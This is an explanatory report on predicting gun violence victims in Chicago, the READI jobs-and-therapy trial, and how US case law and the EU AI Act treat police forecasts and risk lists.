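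READI Chicago was a programme that offered jobs and therapy to men at high risk of gun violence. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one participant under the name Terrel. By the time he finished eighth grade, he was selling drugs and had been shot at. Then his mother was killed, and a gang became his family. Of the men in the READI trial, 35 per cent had been shot before they were referred and 98 per cent had been arrested, on average 17 times.

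RAND noted that methods for finding violent groups also find likely victims. Arrest records can help identify people who need protection, but police could also treat a list of likely victims as a list of suspects.

### Shootings among people arrested together

Researchers can trace some of this violence through records of who was arrested with whom. In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, Green, Horel and Papachristos linked people whom Chicago police had arrested together between 2006 and 2014. Of the 138,163 people in the largest connected group, 9,773 (7 per cent) had been shot.

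The team fitted a self-exciting model like PredPol's, but in theirs each shooting raises the risk for the victim's associates, especially the closest ones, rather than for a place. Using the model, they attributed 63 per cent of the shootings in the group to this contagion. On average, a victim was shot 125 days after the associate whose shooting had raised his risk the most. In Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*, Papachristos says that outreach or trauma workers could use those three to four months to help the people around a victim.

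The 63 per cent figure is uncertain for the same reason as PredPol's split between background burglaries and aftershocks. If two friends are shot because they share enemies, the model may count the second shooting as contagion.

Green and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick out victims in advance. Each day they selected the 1 per cent of the group at highest risk. A random 1 per cent would include about 1 per cent of the victims. Using demographics alone, they found 4.3 per cent of the victims, and adding contagion raised this to 6.5 per cent. But Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, point out that the team fitted and tested the model on the same data, and that some of the arrests linking people happened after the forecast would have been used.

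Network analysis can also show who is getting help. Northwestern Neighborhood & Network Initiative's *A Network Analysis of Three Weekends of Shootings in Chicago* (2021) examined 416 shootings from the summer of 2020 and found 214 of the victims in the arrest network. Nearly half of the victims did not appear in it. The circles of the 214 who did, including friends of friends, contained 1,185 people, of whom only about 41 were in the outreach programmes the researchers checked.

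### Predicting who will be shot

Heller and colleagues built a model that avoids the problems they found in the earlier work. It estimates a person's risk of being shot, fatally or not, in Chicago over the next 18 months, excluding suicides and shootings by police.

They started with 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019. The model made predictions for people with at least one arrest or two reports of being a crime victim in the previous 50 months. It used 1,411 facts about each person, including their age, their past arrests and injuries, and those of people connected to them through earlier incidents. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

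The team tested it on a later period than the ones they had used to build it, starting in April 2018.

| Group | People | Shot within 18 months | Share shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people with the highest predicted risk | 500 | 83 | 16.6% |
| 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a prediction | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% |
| Whole city | About 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.2% |

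A precision of 16.6 per cent is very high for such a rare event. Still, five out of six people in the top group were not shot, and the group contained only 2 per cent of the city's victims. A third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to receive a prediction.

The ranking could nevertheless justify an expensive programme. Heller and colleagues use an estimate that each gunshot injury costs society about $2.3 million. Nobody has shown that a programme can halve the risk for the 500 people ranked highest, but one that did would prevent about 41 shootings and be worth up to $190,900 per person.

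Removing the information about a person's associates from this model made surprisingly little difference to its results for groups larger than about 2,500 people, apparently because the person's own arrest history already captured much of that information. Removing the arrest history instead reduced the number of victims from 486 to 432 among the 4,244 people the model ranked at highest risk.

### Why it matters which event the model predicts

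Police know about most people who are shot but rarely find out who shot them. Hospitals in Illinois must report gunshot wounds, and in surveys of jail inmates, almost all who had been shot said they had sought medical care. But in the early 2010s, fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 people who shoot someone and 100 people who are shot. Police arrest 20 of the shooters in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. A model trained to predict arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, while one trained to predict injuries will predict about 100 victims in each. The second model can also learn to give an arrest less weight in the first neighbourhood, where police make more of them.

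Heller and colleagues found that their predictions were right on average for Black people, even though police records include Black residents far more often than white ones. When the model gave Black people a 10 per cent risk, for example, about 10 per cent of them were shot. For Hispanic people with the highest scores, the model somewhat overestimated the risk. Leaving race out of the data made almost no difference.

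A model's predictions can be right on average and still rank individuals wrongly. If police arrest people more readily on one street than on the next, and the model can't detect the difference, it may rank a man on the first street above a man on the second who is in more danger. Bias in arrests can therefore still affect who gets help.

The cut-off also affects who gets help. A programme that served only the 4,244 people with the highest scores would reach mostly young Black men, who face the highest risk, and almost no women. It would under-represent older Black men, although they were the largest group of actual victims. It might also miss women shot by their partners, but these women would need a different kind of help anyway.

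### Jobs and therapy in READI Chicago

Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, tested whether a programme called READI could help men at this level of risk. Between August 2017 and March 2020, they randomly assigned 2,456 men from five of Chicago's most violent neighbourhoods either to be offered a place or to be in a control group. Men in the control group could look for help elsewhere.

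READI offered 18 months of paid work for up to 29.5 hours a week, at first mostly on crews that cleaned parks or packed food. Participants had group sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week. They practised noticing the thoughts that turn an insult into a fight, such as assuming a stranger means them harm, and responding differently. Outreach workers helped them with problems such as homelessness and sometimes negotiated truces between rivals who would be working together.

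Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for Chicago residents in general. Fifty-five per cent of those offered a place started the programme.

The main outcome was an index that gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Because many men never started the programme, Bhatt and colleagues scaled up the difference between the two groups to estimate the effect on those who did. The table gives their estimates for all participants and for those outreach workers had referred. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the programme had no effect. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, except the one for the index across all participants.

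| Outcome | All participants | p-value | Outreach referrals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of serious violence | 0.049 standard deviations lower | 0.26 | 0.13 standard deviations lower | 0.03 |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower | 0.13 | 79% lower | 0.03 |
| Being shot or killed | 12% lower | 0.8 | 43% lower | 0.08 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% higher | 0.7 | Slightly lower | Not significant |

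The trial therefore found no clear effect on its main outcome. The fall in arrests for shootings is encouraging, but it was only 2.2 arrests per 100 participants, or roughly 15 in all. It is borderline significant on its own (p = 0.05) and not significant after the adjustment. Police also record this outcome badly, though that should affect both groups alike unless the programme changed a man's chance of being caught.

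Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. On that measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03), at least four times what the programme cost. Shootings and killings account for most of this estimate, so it depends heavily on the same small number of events. The estimate is a reasonable argument for trying the programme again, but it doesn't independently confirm that READI reduced violence.

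Later accounts present the results with more confidence. Grewal and colleagues write that READI reduced arrests for shootings and homicides by 65 per cent, but don't mention the adjusted p-value. Their report draws on 99 interviews conducted in 2022 with current and former participants. Such interviews can suggest why the programme might work, but can't establish that it did. The original trial team planned to follow the men for 40 months, but the project's website, UChicago Crime Lab's *Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) Chicago*, lists no results from that follow-up.

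Chicago has spent heavily on similar work. It recorded 417 homicides in 2025, its lowest total in 60 years, according to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station. Arne Duncan, who founded the anti-violence programme Chicago CRED, gave much of the credit to the more than $100 million a year that the state invests. He may be right, but a citywide total has no control group, so it can't show which programmes helped or whether killings would have fallen without them.

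### Names from a computer and names from the street

READI found its participants in three ways. An algorithm picked men from police records, outreach workers suggested men they knew or had heard about, and staff found others who were leaving jail or on parole. The algorithm was related to Heller and colleagues' later model, but it predicted whether a man would either be the victim of a violent gun crime or be arrested for one.

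Only 37 per cent of the men the algorithm picked started the programme, compared with 78 per cent of those referred by outreach workers. Outreach workers couldn't find many of the men it picked, and some of those they did find distrusted them, already had jobs or had moved away.

The algorithm predicted an average risk of 14 per cent for the men it selected and 9 per cent for the men outreach workers selected. Yet in the control group, the two sets of men were involved in gun violence at similar rates. The outreach workers evidently knew about dangers that weren't in the police records, such as a dispute that had just started.

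READI worked better for men referred by outreach workers, but only if the algorithm also gave them a high risk score. Three-quarters of the outreach workers' referrals had lower scores or too little recent police contact to be scored, and the programme had almost no measurable effect on these men. This suggests combining the two methods, perhaps by having outreach workers suggest names and using the algorithm to help set priorities. Bhatt and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the subgroups are small. They also can't rule out that outreach workers had better relationships with the men they had referred.

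The trial found no significant change in any outcome for the men picked by the algorithm alone. That isn't strong evidence that READI didn't help them, because so few of them took part that even a fairly large benefit would have been hard to detect.

### One ranking, two uses

Suppose a city has a list of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk of being shot, 83 of whom will be shot. It could ask a community group to offer all 500 a job and therapy, or it could send police to their homes. The list has the same errors either way, but the consequences for the 417 people who won't be shot are very different.

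A man can turn down an unneeded job offer, and if he accepts, the main cost is money that could have helped someone else (about $52,000 per participant in READI). But he can't stop the police from coming back after an unneeded visit. If they arrest him for something minor, his score may rise. The visit might also endanger him if his neighbours conclude that he is an informer.

In Chicago, the police's Strategic Subject List and READI's algorithm made similar predictions about who would be involved in gun violence, as either victim or offender. The 2013 police pilot was followed by more arrests of people on the list and no fewer shootings of them. Participation in READI was voluntary, and the trial found no sign that the programme increased arrests among the men its algorithm had picked. The comparison is rough because the two programmes chose different people in different years, but it supports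 the argument that the harm a prediction does depends more on the intervention that follows than on the event predicted.

A prediction that someone will be shot is not an accusation, so it gives police no reason to restrain him. Heller and colleagues can check how well they predict victims, but they can't tell how well the same scores would identify shooters, since most shooters are never caught. They conclude that it would be hard to justify using the scores to direct policing.

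Offers of help can also do harm. Some men in Chicago were afraid to leave their own block or to work alongside rivals, and there were occasional shootings at READI's sites. Approaching a man clumsily could show his enemies where he is or make him think he needs a gun. If police learn of a specific threat to someone's life, a warning from an officer may be what he needs, but they can base it on evidence of that threat without ranking everyone in the city by risk.

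### Keeping a list of victims from becoming a list of suspects

The obvious objection to any such list is that people other than its makers may end up using it. Many of those most likely to be shot have long arrest records and some will shoot others, so after a killing detectives might ask for the list to look for suspects. A later mayor or police chief could also change the purpose of a programme that began as an offer of help.

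One safeguard is to keep the names from the police. In READI, the researchers gave community organisations publicly available information about the men the algorithm had picked, and shared nothing about them with law enforcement. They designed this arrangement after consulting residents of the neighbourhoods. Green and colleagues likewise recommend that likely victims receive social services, "not additional police surveillance".

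Even if someone else holds the list, the police could make their own, because they own the records it is made from. They wouldn't need a sophisticated model. When Heller and colleagues used a simple linear formula with only ten facts about each person, they found 419 future victims among the 4,244 people ranked at highest risk, compared with 486 for the full model. A city that wants to protect people on the list therefore also has to limit what police may do with their own data.

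Such a rule could forbid police and prosecutors to use a victim score when deciding whom to stop, arrest or charge. It could also keep scores out of arrest reports, where Chicago's police used to put them, and require an outside body to check who had searched for them. Deleting each score after 18 months, when the forecast period ends, would prevent an old prediction from affecting someone for years.

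Consent is harder to arrange. Men could refuse to join READI, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be scored. Asking more than 300,000 people, most of them in little danger, would be impractical. A programme can still explain how it found someone, ask before it records anything more about him, and delete his details if he says no. It must not penalise men who refuse, or threaten those who take part with harsher charges, as the Chicago police did on their home visits.

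Hospital nurses can ask patients' permission before assessing their risk of being shot, and may reach people who have no police record. *Network analysis of risk factors for firearm assault* cites research in which more than one in seven young adults arriving at urban emergency departments reported recent involvement in gun violence, including threats. The patients in that research included aggressors as well as victims, so their answers would also interest detectives. Patients in the most danger may not answer if they think the police will see what they say.

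## How does US law treat each aim?

US law mostly regulates how police act on a prediction, and seldom the prediction itself. The main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article about predictive policing at the US border, explains that ranking streets or people by risk is neither a search nor a seizure, so police need no warrant to do it. The amendment starts to matter when an officer acts on the ranking.

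| What police do | What the Fourth Amendment generally requires |
|---|---|
| Patrol a street, or ask questions that people are free to ignore | No particular suspicion |
| Stop someone briefly | Reasonable suspicion of a crime |
| Pat down someone they have lawfully stopped | Reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous |
| Arrest someone | Probable cause, a stronger basis for believing that the person has committed a crime |
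| Search a home | Usually a warrant supported by probable cause |

Police can often act on a prediction without having to defend it. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the driver, whatever the officer's motive. The Montana sergeant stopped Kyle Olson after a tip from the Border Patrol, but gave an obstructed number plate as the reason. If the plate was obstructed, the stop was probably lawful even if the tip was worthless.

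The law limits how police obtain some of the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government carries out a search when it collects information about someone's long-term movements. The ACLU (2020), an American civil liberties group, relied on that ruling when it challenged planes that filmed the streets of Baltimore. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled against the Baltimore programme in 2021. But most place forecasts and offender lists use crime reports and arrest records that police already hold, so *Carpenter* hardly affects them.

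### Places and the "high-crime area"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) is the leading case on how much a location can add to suspicion. In September 1995, eight Chicago officers in four cars drove into an area known for heavy drug dealing. Wardlow, who was standing beside a building holding an opaque bag, looked towards them and ran. Two officers caught him, and one patted him down and found a loaded handgun.

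The court upheld the stop by five votes to four. It said being in an area of expected criminal activity is not enough for reasonable suspicion, but officers don't have to ignore what they know about a location. Wardlow had also run away without obvious reason. The majority admitted it had no studies of what such behaviour implies, and said judges must rely on "commonsense judgments and inferences about human behavior".

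Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the other four justices, thought the officer's brief testimony too weak to justify the stop. He noted that people run to catch a bus or get out of the rain, and that some innocent people, particularly minorities and residents of high-crime areas, run because they think contact with the police is dangerous. If he was right, a high-crime area can make running from the police less suspicious. The highest court in Massachusetts used similar reasoning in 2016, when it held that a Black man in Boston might have run to avoid racial profiling.

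The Supreme Court didn't define a high-crime area in *Wardlow*, and no general definition has emerged since. *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019) reports that the few lower courts to consider how large such an area can be have mostly favoured something like a block or an intersection over a whole neighbourhood. Courts often accept an officer's word that an area qualifies.

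Grunwald and Fagan studied how New York police used the term "high-crime area" in more than two million stops between 2007 and 2012. After each stop, the officer had to tick boxes on a form to record the reasons for it. Officers ticked "high-crime area" in 57 per cent of stops overall, and in at least 30 per cent in nearly every part of the city. Crime rates explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether officers ticked the box. The racial make-up of the neighbourhood and the identity of the officer were both better predictors.

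Stops in which officers gave this reason were also less likely to lead to an arrest or uncover a weapon, after allowing for the other reasons on the form. Officers may have cited it to support their weakest stops. Fagan had been an expert witness against the New York police in a lawsuit over these stops. The forms also record what officers wrote afterwards, not what they thought at the time. But prosecutors rely on the same kind of after-the-fact explanation in court, so the weak link to crime is still a serious problem for *Wardlow*.

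### Can a forecast make an area "high-crime"?

Nothing in *Wardlow* prevents a court from treating a software forecast as evidence that an area is high-crime. Judges often accept an officer's unsupported statement that an area is high-crime, so it would be odd for them to refuse a map based on crime records. The law professor Andrew Ferguson predicted that they would accept it. His *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) argued that a forecast is "never enough alone" to justify a stop, but that police would use forecasts to justify stops under existing case law.

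Ferguson's main example was a pair of arrests at a California parking garage that helped make predictive policing famous. Officers watching the garage because of a forecast saw two women peering into car windows. One turned out to have an outstanding warrant and the other was carrying drugs. Ferguson thought it debatable whether peering into cars would have justified a stop without the forecast. He also cites a later newspaper report that police first stopped the women under a local law against trespassing in car parks, in which case the officers may not have needed the forecast to justify the stop.

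There is a reasonable argument that forecasts would protect residents better than the label "high-crime area" does. Ferguson (2011), in *Crime Mapping and the Fourth Amendment*, proposed that courts drop the term and look at specific, mapped patterns of crime. Koss (2015) likewise argued that courts could use predictive software to restore rights in places that police call high-crime, and gave an example in which the software identifies an area only 500 feet across. An officer who stopped someone three streets away could then no longer rely on the whole neighbourhood's reputation. A forecast of burglary also wouldn't help justify a search for drugs.

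Another law professor, Fabio Arcila, accepted in *Nuance, Technology, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that courts would probably use forecasts as Ferguson expected, but thought they shouldn't. A forecast predicts future crime without identifying a particular person, whereas suspicion has traditionally been based on something a particular person has said or done. Arcila argued that an officer who starts with a forecast should therefore need more evidence from observation, while Ferguson had suggested that a forecast for a specific area might allow police to act on less.

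Police can stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a completed felony or an imminent crime. Arcila asks whether a crime would count as imminent if the forecast covered three months, three weeks, three days or three hours. A defendant would have to learn the period covered and how the software made the forecast, but a vendor might withhold this as a trade secret.

Reasonable suspicion also depends on how likely a particular person is to be involved in crime, whereas forecasts estimate the amount of crime in an area. If a flagged block has six times as many robberies as an average block but also six times as many people walking through it, each of them is no more likely to be a robber than a person on the average block.

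Suppose the two blocks are equally busy, and that 1 in 100,000 people on the average block and 6 in 100,000 on the flagged one are about to commit a robbery. The forecast alone is almost useless for deciding whom to stop. But if an officer sees behaviour that is 1,000 times as common among people about to commit a robbery as among others, the chance that the person is about to commit one is about 1 per cent on the average block and 6 per cent on the flagged one. An accurate forecast can therefore matter, but only if the officer also sees revealing behaviour and the risk per person really is higher on the flagged block.

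Arcila would let police use forecasts to decide where to send officers but would exclude forecasts from the legal test for a stop. He points to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which first allowed stops based on reasonable suspicion. In that case, an experienced officer watched several men repeatedly look into a shop window. Police could use a forecast to decide where to post such an officer, but the grounds for a stop would have to come from what he saw. This would keep most of the forecast's practical value without reducing the rights of everyone on the street.

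Ferguson now recommends much the same. In his slides for the National Academies (Ferguson, in *Place-Based Predictive Policing*), he proposes that predicted high-risk areas should not count towards reasonable suspicion or probable cause. This is a clear change of emphasis from his earlier prediction about what courts would do, though it doesn't contradict it.

This rule would work only if courts also became stricter about the older "high-crime" label. Otherwise an officer could leave the forecast out of his testimony and say he knew from experience that the block was high-crime. A court also can't stop the forecast from influencing how the officer interprets what he sees. An officer sent to look for burglars may suspect a man who is carrying a large bag to the gym.

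### What the judges said in *Curry*

In *United States v. Curry* (2020), Fourth Circuit judges argued with unusual directness about predictive policing. In September 2017, four officers were patrolling Creighton Court, a public housing estate in Richmond, Virginia, where there had been six shootings and two homicides in three months. They heard gunshots and reached the scene in about 35 seconds. They had no description of a suspect, but they fanned out and ordered several men who were walking away to show their hands and waistbands. One of them, Billy Curry, did not fully comply, and after a struggle the officers found a revolver.

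The court ruled nine to six that prosecutors couldn't use the gun as evidence. The government had conceded on appeal that the officers had no reasonable suspicion about Curry, but argued that an emergency made the stop lawful. The majority replied that the officers had too little specific information to stop people without suspicion. It refused to give the recent shootings "any special weight", since that would make residents easier to stop and search simply because of where they live.

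The court said that the officers were in Creighton Court because of the recent shootings and killings there. The case did not depend on a forecast, so the majority did not decide whether predictive policing is constitutional or whether a software forecast can support a stop.

The judges disagreed about predictive policing in separate opinions, which are not binding. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who dissented, said that the ruling had "delivered a gut-punch to predictive policing". He argued that cities that send officers to violent areas in advance get a faster response but have less information about suspects, and that poor neighbourhoods would suffer if courts made this impossible. Chief Judge Roger Gregory replied that police remained free to identify likely crime locations and send officers there, but that the Constitution limited how those officers treated the residents.

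Judge Stephanie Thacker called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large" and cited the risk that biased records will produce biased forecasts. Judge James Wynn thought courts were poorly equipped to judge the statistics and should leave such policy choices to elected bodies. But he also thought judges must understand how a technology works before they rule on it.

Gregory's argument is stronger than Wilkinson's. The ruling did not stop the city from sending extra patrols, which had already put the officers within 35 seconds of the gunfire. But Wilkinson is right that a fast response is less useful if officers can't then stop anyone, and six of the 15 judges thought these officers had acted reasonably.

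Residents have little chance of successfully challenging the patrols themselves, even if skewed records send too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone who claims racial discrimination under the Constitution must generally prove that the government intended it, and an unequal effect isn't enough. The Justice Department also had rules against unjustified discriminatory effects, which applied to the many police departments that receive its grants, but it repealed them in December 2025.

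### Future offenders

A high score on an offender list is weak grounds for a stop because it doesn't point to any particular crime. Suppose a man has a 10 per cent chance of committing a shooting within 18 months, which would be an extremely high score. If the risk is spread evenly, his chance of doing so on a given day is about 1 in 5,500. That is far too low to give reasonable suspicion to an officer who sees him walking to a shop.

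A person's risk score can affect how police treat them. Ferguson (2018), in *The Legal Risks of Big Data Policing*, asks whether a Chicago officer who knew that someone had the highest possible score would approach that person differently or be quicker to use force. The officer might also find ordinary behaviour more suspicious, and a court would then have to decide how much weight to give a score of unknown accuracy.

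People on parole or probation have less protection from searches. In *Samson v. California* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that let police search parolees without any suspicion. The ruling supports, at least for parolees, the usual defence of offender lists, which is that police may take precautions with people already under supervision.

One federal rule, Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, does regulate a kind of list. It covers criminal intelligence systems that run on certain federal grants and share information between agencies. Such a system may hold intelligence about a person only if the person is reasonably suspected of involvement in criminal activity and the information is relevant to that activity. Agencies must review each entry and delete it within five years unless they can show that it still meets this standard. They may share it only with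 people who need it for police work.

A score based on age and past arrests would have trouble meeting that test, because it estimates what someone may do rather than identifying an activity he is involved in now. But a department can avoid the rule by paying for and keeping its own list. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary arrest records, so police can calculate scores from them at any time.

The lawsuit over Pasco County's home visits tested several constitutional limits on what police may do with a list. The residents challenged the repeated visits as unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court had explained that an officer without a warrant may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor might, but must leave if nobody invites him to stay. The residents argued that deputies went well beyond this by returning repeatedly and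 looking around the property.

They also argued that the sheriff had violated their First Amendment freedom of association by punishing people for being related to someone on the list. They said he had violated their Fourteenth Amendment right to due process, too, by giving them no notice and no way to object. *Paul v. Davis* (1976) made the due process claim harder to win. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. A person on an offender list therefore usually has to show some further harm, such as the loss of a job or legal right.

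The Pasco residents suffered much more than a bad reputation. But the sheriff's admission in the settlement doesn't bind other courts, so it leaves open whether merely putting someone on such a list can violate the Constitution.

### Past crimes

The Fourth Amendment's standards fit suspect identification better than forecasting, because a court can ask whether the evidence connects a particular person to a known crime. Officers may use a geographic profile or a ranked list to decide whose alibi to check first, but they need reasonable suspicion to stop that person and probable cause to arrest him.

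Courts have refused to turn either standard into a percentage. But a database match with a 5 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example of 21 matches, is plainly too weak for an arrest. It might support a brief stop if the officer also had other evidence, such as a sighting near the scene. Once a second clue raises the chance to 71 per cent, a judge could well find probable cause.

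A defendant can challenge the evidence in court, an opportunity that someone on an offender list may never get. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the defence. If software ranked someone else above the defendant, its list could be such evidence. Ferguson points out that lawyers and judges have yet to work out how this duty applies to large police data systems, and a defence lawyer can't ask for a list without knowing it exists.

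### Victims whom police fail to protect

If police wrongly rate someone as being at low risk and fail to protect her, she usually has no claim under the US Constitution. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a man was abusing his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the right to due process limits what the state may do to people, but doesn't generally require it to protect them from one another.

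*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) went further. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Jessica Gonzales had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order against her husband. In 1999 he took their three daughters. She repeatedly asked the police for help, but they made no serious effort to find him, and he killed the girls. Under Colorado law, police "shall" arrest anyone who breaks such an order, but the court held that even this wording left them some discretion.

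A woman with a low risk score is in a weaker legal position than Gonzales was, because a judge had recognised the danger to Gonzales and told the police what to do, whereas the police can do less for a woman with a low score. If an American police force made the mistake that Madrid's police made with Lobna Hemid, the victim's family would probably have no constitutional case, even if officers had filled in the questionnaire carelessly.

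There are exceptions. Police must protect people they hold in custody. Most federal appeals courts also allow a claim if officers created or increased the danger, for example by telling a violent man where his wife was hiding. If police gave domestic violence less attention because most victims were women, a victim could claim unequal treatment, but she would have to prove that the police intended to discriminate.

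State law sometimes gives victims more recourse. In New York, a victim may be able to sue a city if police promised to protect her, knew that inaction could lead to harm, and dealt with her directly, and if she reasonably relied on the promise. A low risk score wouldn't meet those conditions, but an officer's promise that police would watch her house from a patrol car might, if she stayed there because of it.

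The law therefore offers more remedies for false positives than for false negatives. Someone whom police search because of a false positive can ask a court to exclude the evidence or award damages. Someone they ignore because of a false negative usually can't do either, although in domestic violence a missed warning tends to be the worse mistake. A neighbourhood that gets too few patrols because its residents rarely report crime usually has no remedy either. Police departments have less legal reason to worry about missed warnings, though they may still do so because of public anger after a killing.

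### Rules for the tools themselves

A few cities regulate the software directly. Santa Cruz, California, passed an ordinance in 2020 that bans software for predicting where crime will happen, who is likely to commit it or who may be affected by it. The city council can approve an exception only if peer-reviewed research shows that the technology protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. The ban still appears to be in force. Oakland, also in California, adopted a ban soon afterwards, and voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved one in 2021.

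New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020. In 2022 the city council changed the ordinance to let police use facial recognition for a range of serious crimes, and one provision also seemed to loosen the ban on predictive policing. It is unclear how much of that ban remains.

Bans like these may change policing less than they seem to. Oakland's definition excludes software that only maps past crimes, and a map of past crimes may send patrols to most of the same places. Police could also still draw up an offender list by hand, as some areas of Los Angeles in effect did. But a ban does keep a city from buying software it can't inspect, and makes the council responsible for any exception. Other cities set conditions instead. Pittsburgh requires its council's approval before police use predictive software, and San Jose, California, has rules on AI for all its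 departments, including the police, according to Spitler.

State laws rarely mention predictive policing by name, but some general AI laws may affect it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans government bodies from using AI for "social scoring", which includes rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that could lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The ban might cover some lists of predicted offenders, but probably not forecasts of where crime will happen. Connecticut requires state agencies to list their AI systems and check them for unlawful discrimination, but most police officers work for cities and counties.

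Federal guidance has the same gap. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights, including many used for predictive policing. Thomas notes that this policy did not cover state and local police, who do most of the country's policing. In January 2024, seven members of Congress had asked the Justice Department to stop funding local predictive policing projects until it could ensure the projects would not have a discriminatory impact.

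The budget office replaced that policy in April 2025 with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet its minimum standards for these systems. The standards require agencies to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it and keep a human in charge. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver.

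The memorandum could apply to the Border Patrol's software for choosing which drivers to stop, since its parent agency is federal. But an agency might argue that the software only produced a lead and that an analyst's judgement was the principal basis for the stop. A system used for national security may also be exempt. And a driver stopped because of a faulty prediction couldn't sue under the memorandum, because it instructs agencies and creates no rights for the public.

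## How do European and British law treat each aim?

US law mostly regulates what police do with a prediction, while the European Union also regulates the software that makes it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, sets duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most others alone. How the Act treats a policing tool depends largely on what the tool predicts. Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent law.

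### How the AI Act sorts predictions

| What the software does | Treatment under the AI Act | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts where and when crime will happen, without profiling anyone | Neither banned nor high-risk | None |
| Predicts who will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned | Article 5(1)(d) |
| Assesses in other ways who may offend or reoffend | High-risk | Annex III, point 6(d) |
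| Profiles people to find suspects in a crime | High-risk | Annex III, point 6(e) |
| Assesses who may become a victim of crime | High-risk | Annex III, point 6(a) |

In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as behaviour. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which also include software that decides the priority of emergency calls. That item would apply if a police force in the EU adopted the Manchester researchers' idea of ranking domestic violence calls by computer.

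The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the list. A tool that uses witnesses' descriptions and other personal data to single out possible suspects is high-risk. Software that links burglaries by time, place and method is not high-risk, because it suggests that one person committed them all but doesn't suggest who. A program that then ranked named people by how close they lived to the burglaries would presumably be high-risk.

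Having an officer check the results doesn't exempt a vendor from the high-risk duties. The exemption covers minor tasks, such as checking that a probation officer has filled in every box on a form, but never software that profiles people.

The Act covers only AI, and its definition requires a system to infer how to produce its results. Ferris and Lyall report that most of the automated systems used by European police and criminal justice authorities rely on classic statistics instead. Lists that add up points under rules written by hand, like those in Los Angeles and Pasco County, would probably fall outside the Act. Spain's VioGén, which doesn't use machine learning, may fall outside it too. But *Law Enforcement*, a Commission guide from the AI Act Service Desk, describes domestic violence risk assessment as a "classic example" of a high-risk use.

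### The ban on predicting offenders

The ban has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

- Someone supplies an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
- It does so based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

The ban exists because the law should judge people on what they have actually done. The Act's preamble lists characteristics that can't justify a prediction by themselves, such as nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debt and type of car.

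The ban does not cover predictions about companies or about administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. It can apply to a private firm that makes predictions for the police, but not to a shop that screens customers only to protect its own business. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, notes that the whole Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so a government could use an otherwise banned tool for that purpose. A tool that serves both national security and ordinary policing must still comply.

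### What "solely" means

How much the ban covers depends on the word "solely". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban describe software that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Such software would probably be illegal. Adding one more fact wouldn't necessarily make it legal, because anything beyond the profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

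In another of the Commission's examples, a police department scores children and teenagers on their risk of future violence and property crime, based partly on their relationships. A child can get a higher score because a brother or friend has a high one, or because of the parents' scores. Police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth services. The Commission thinks the ban is likely to cover this system.

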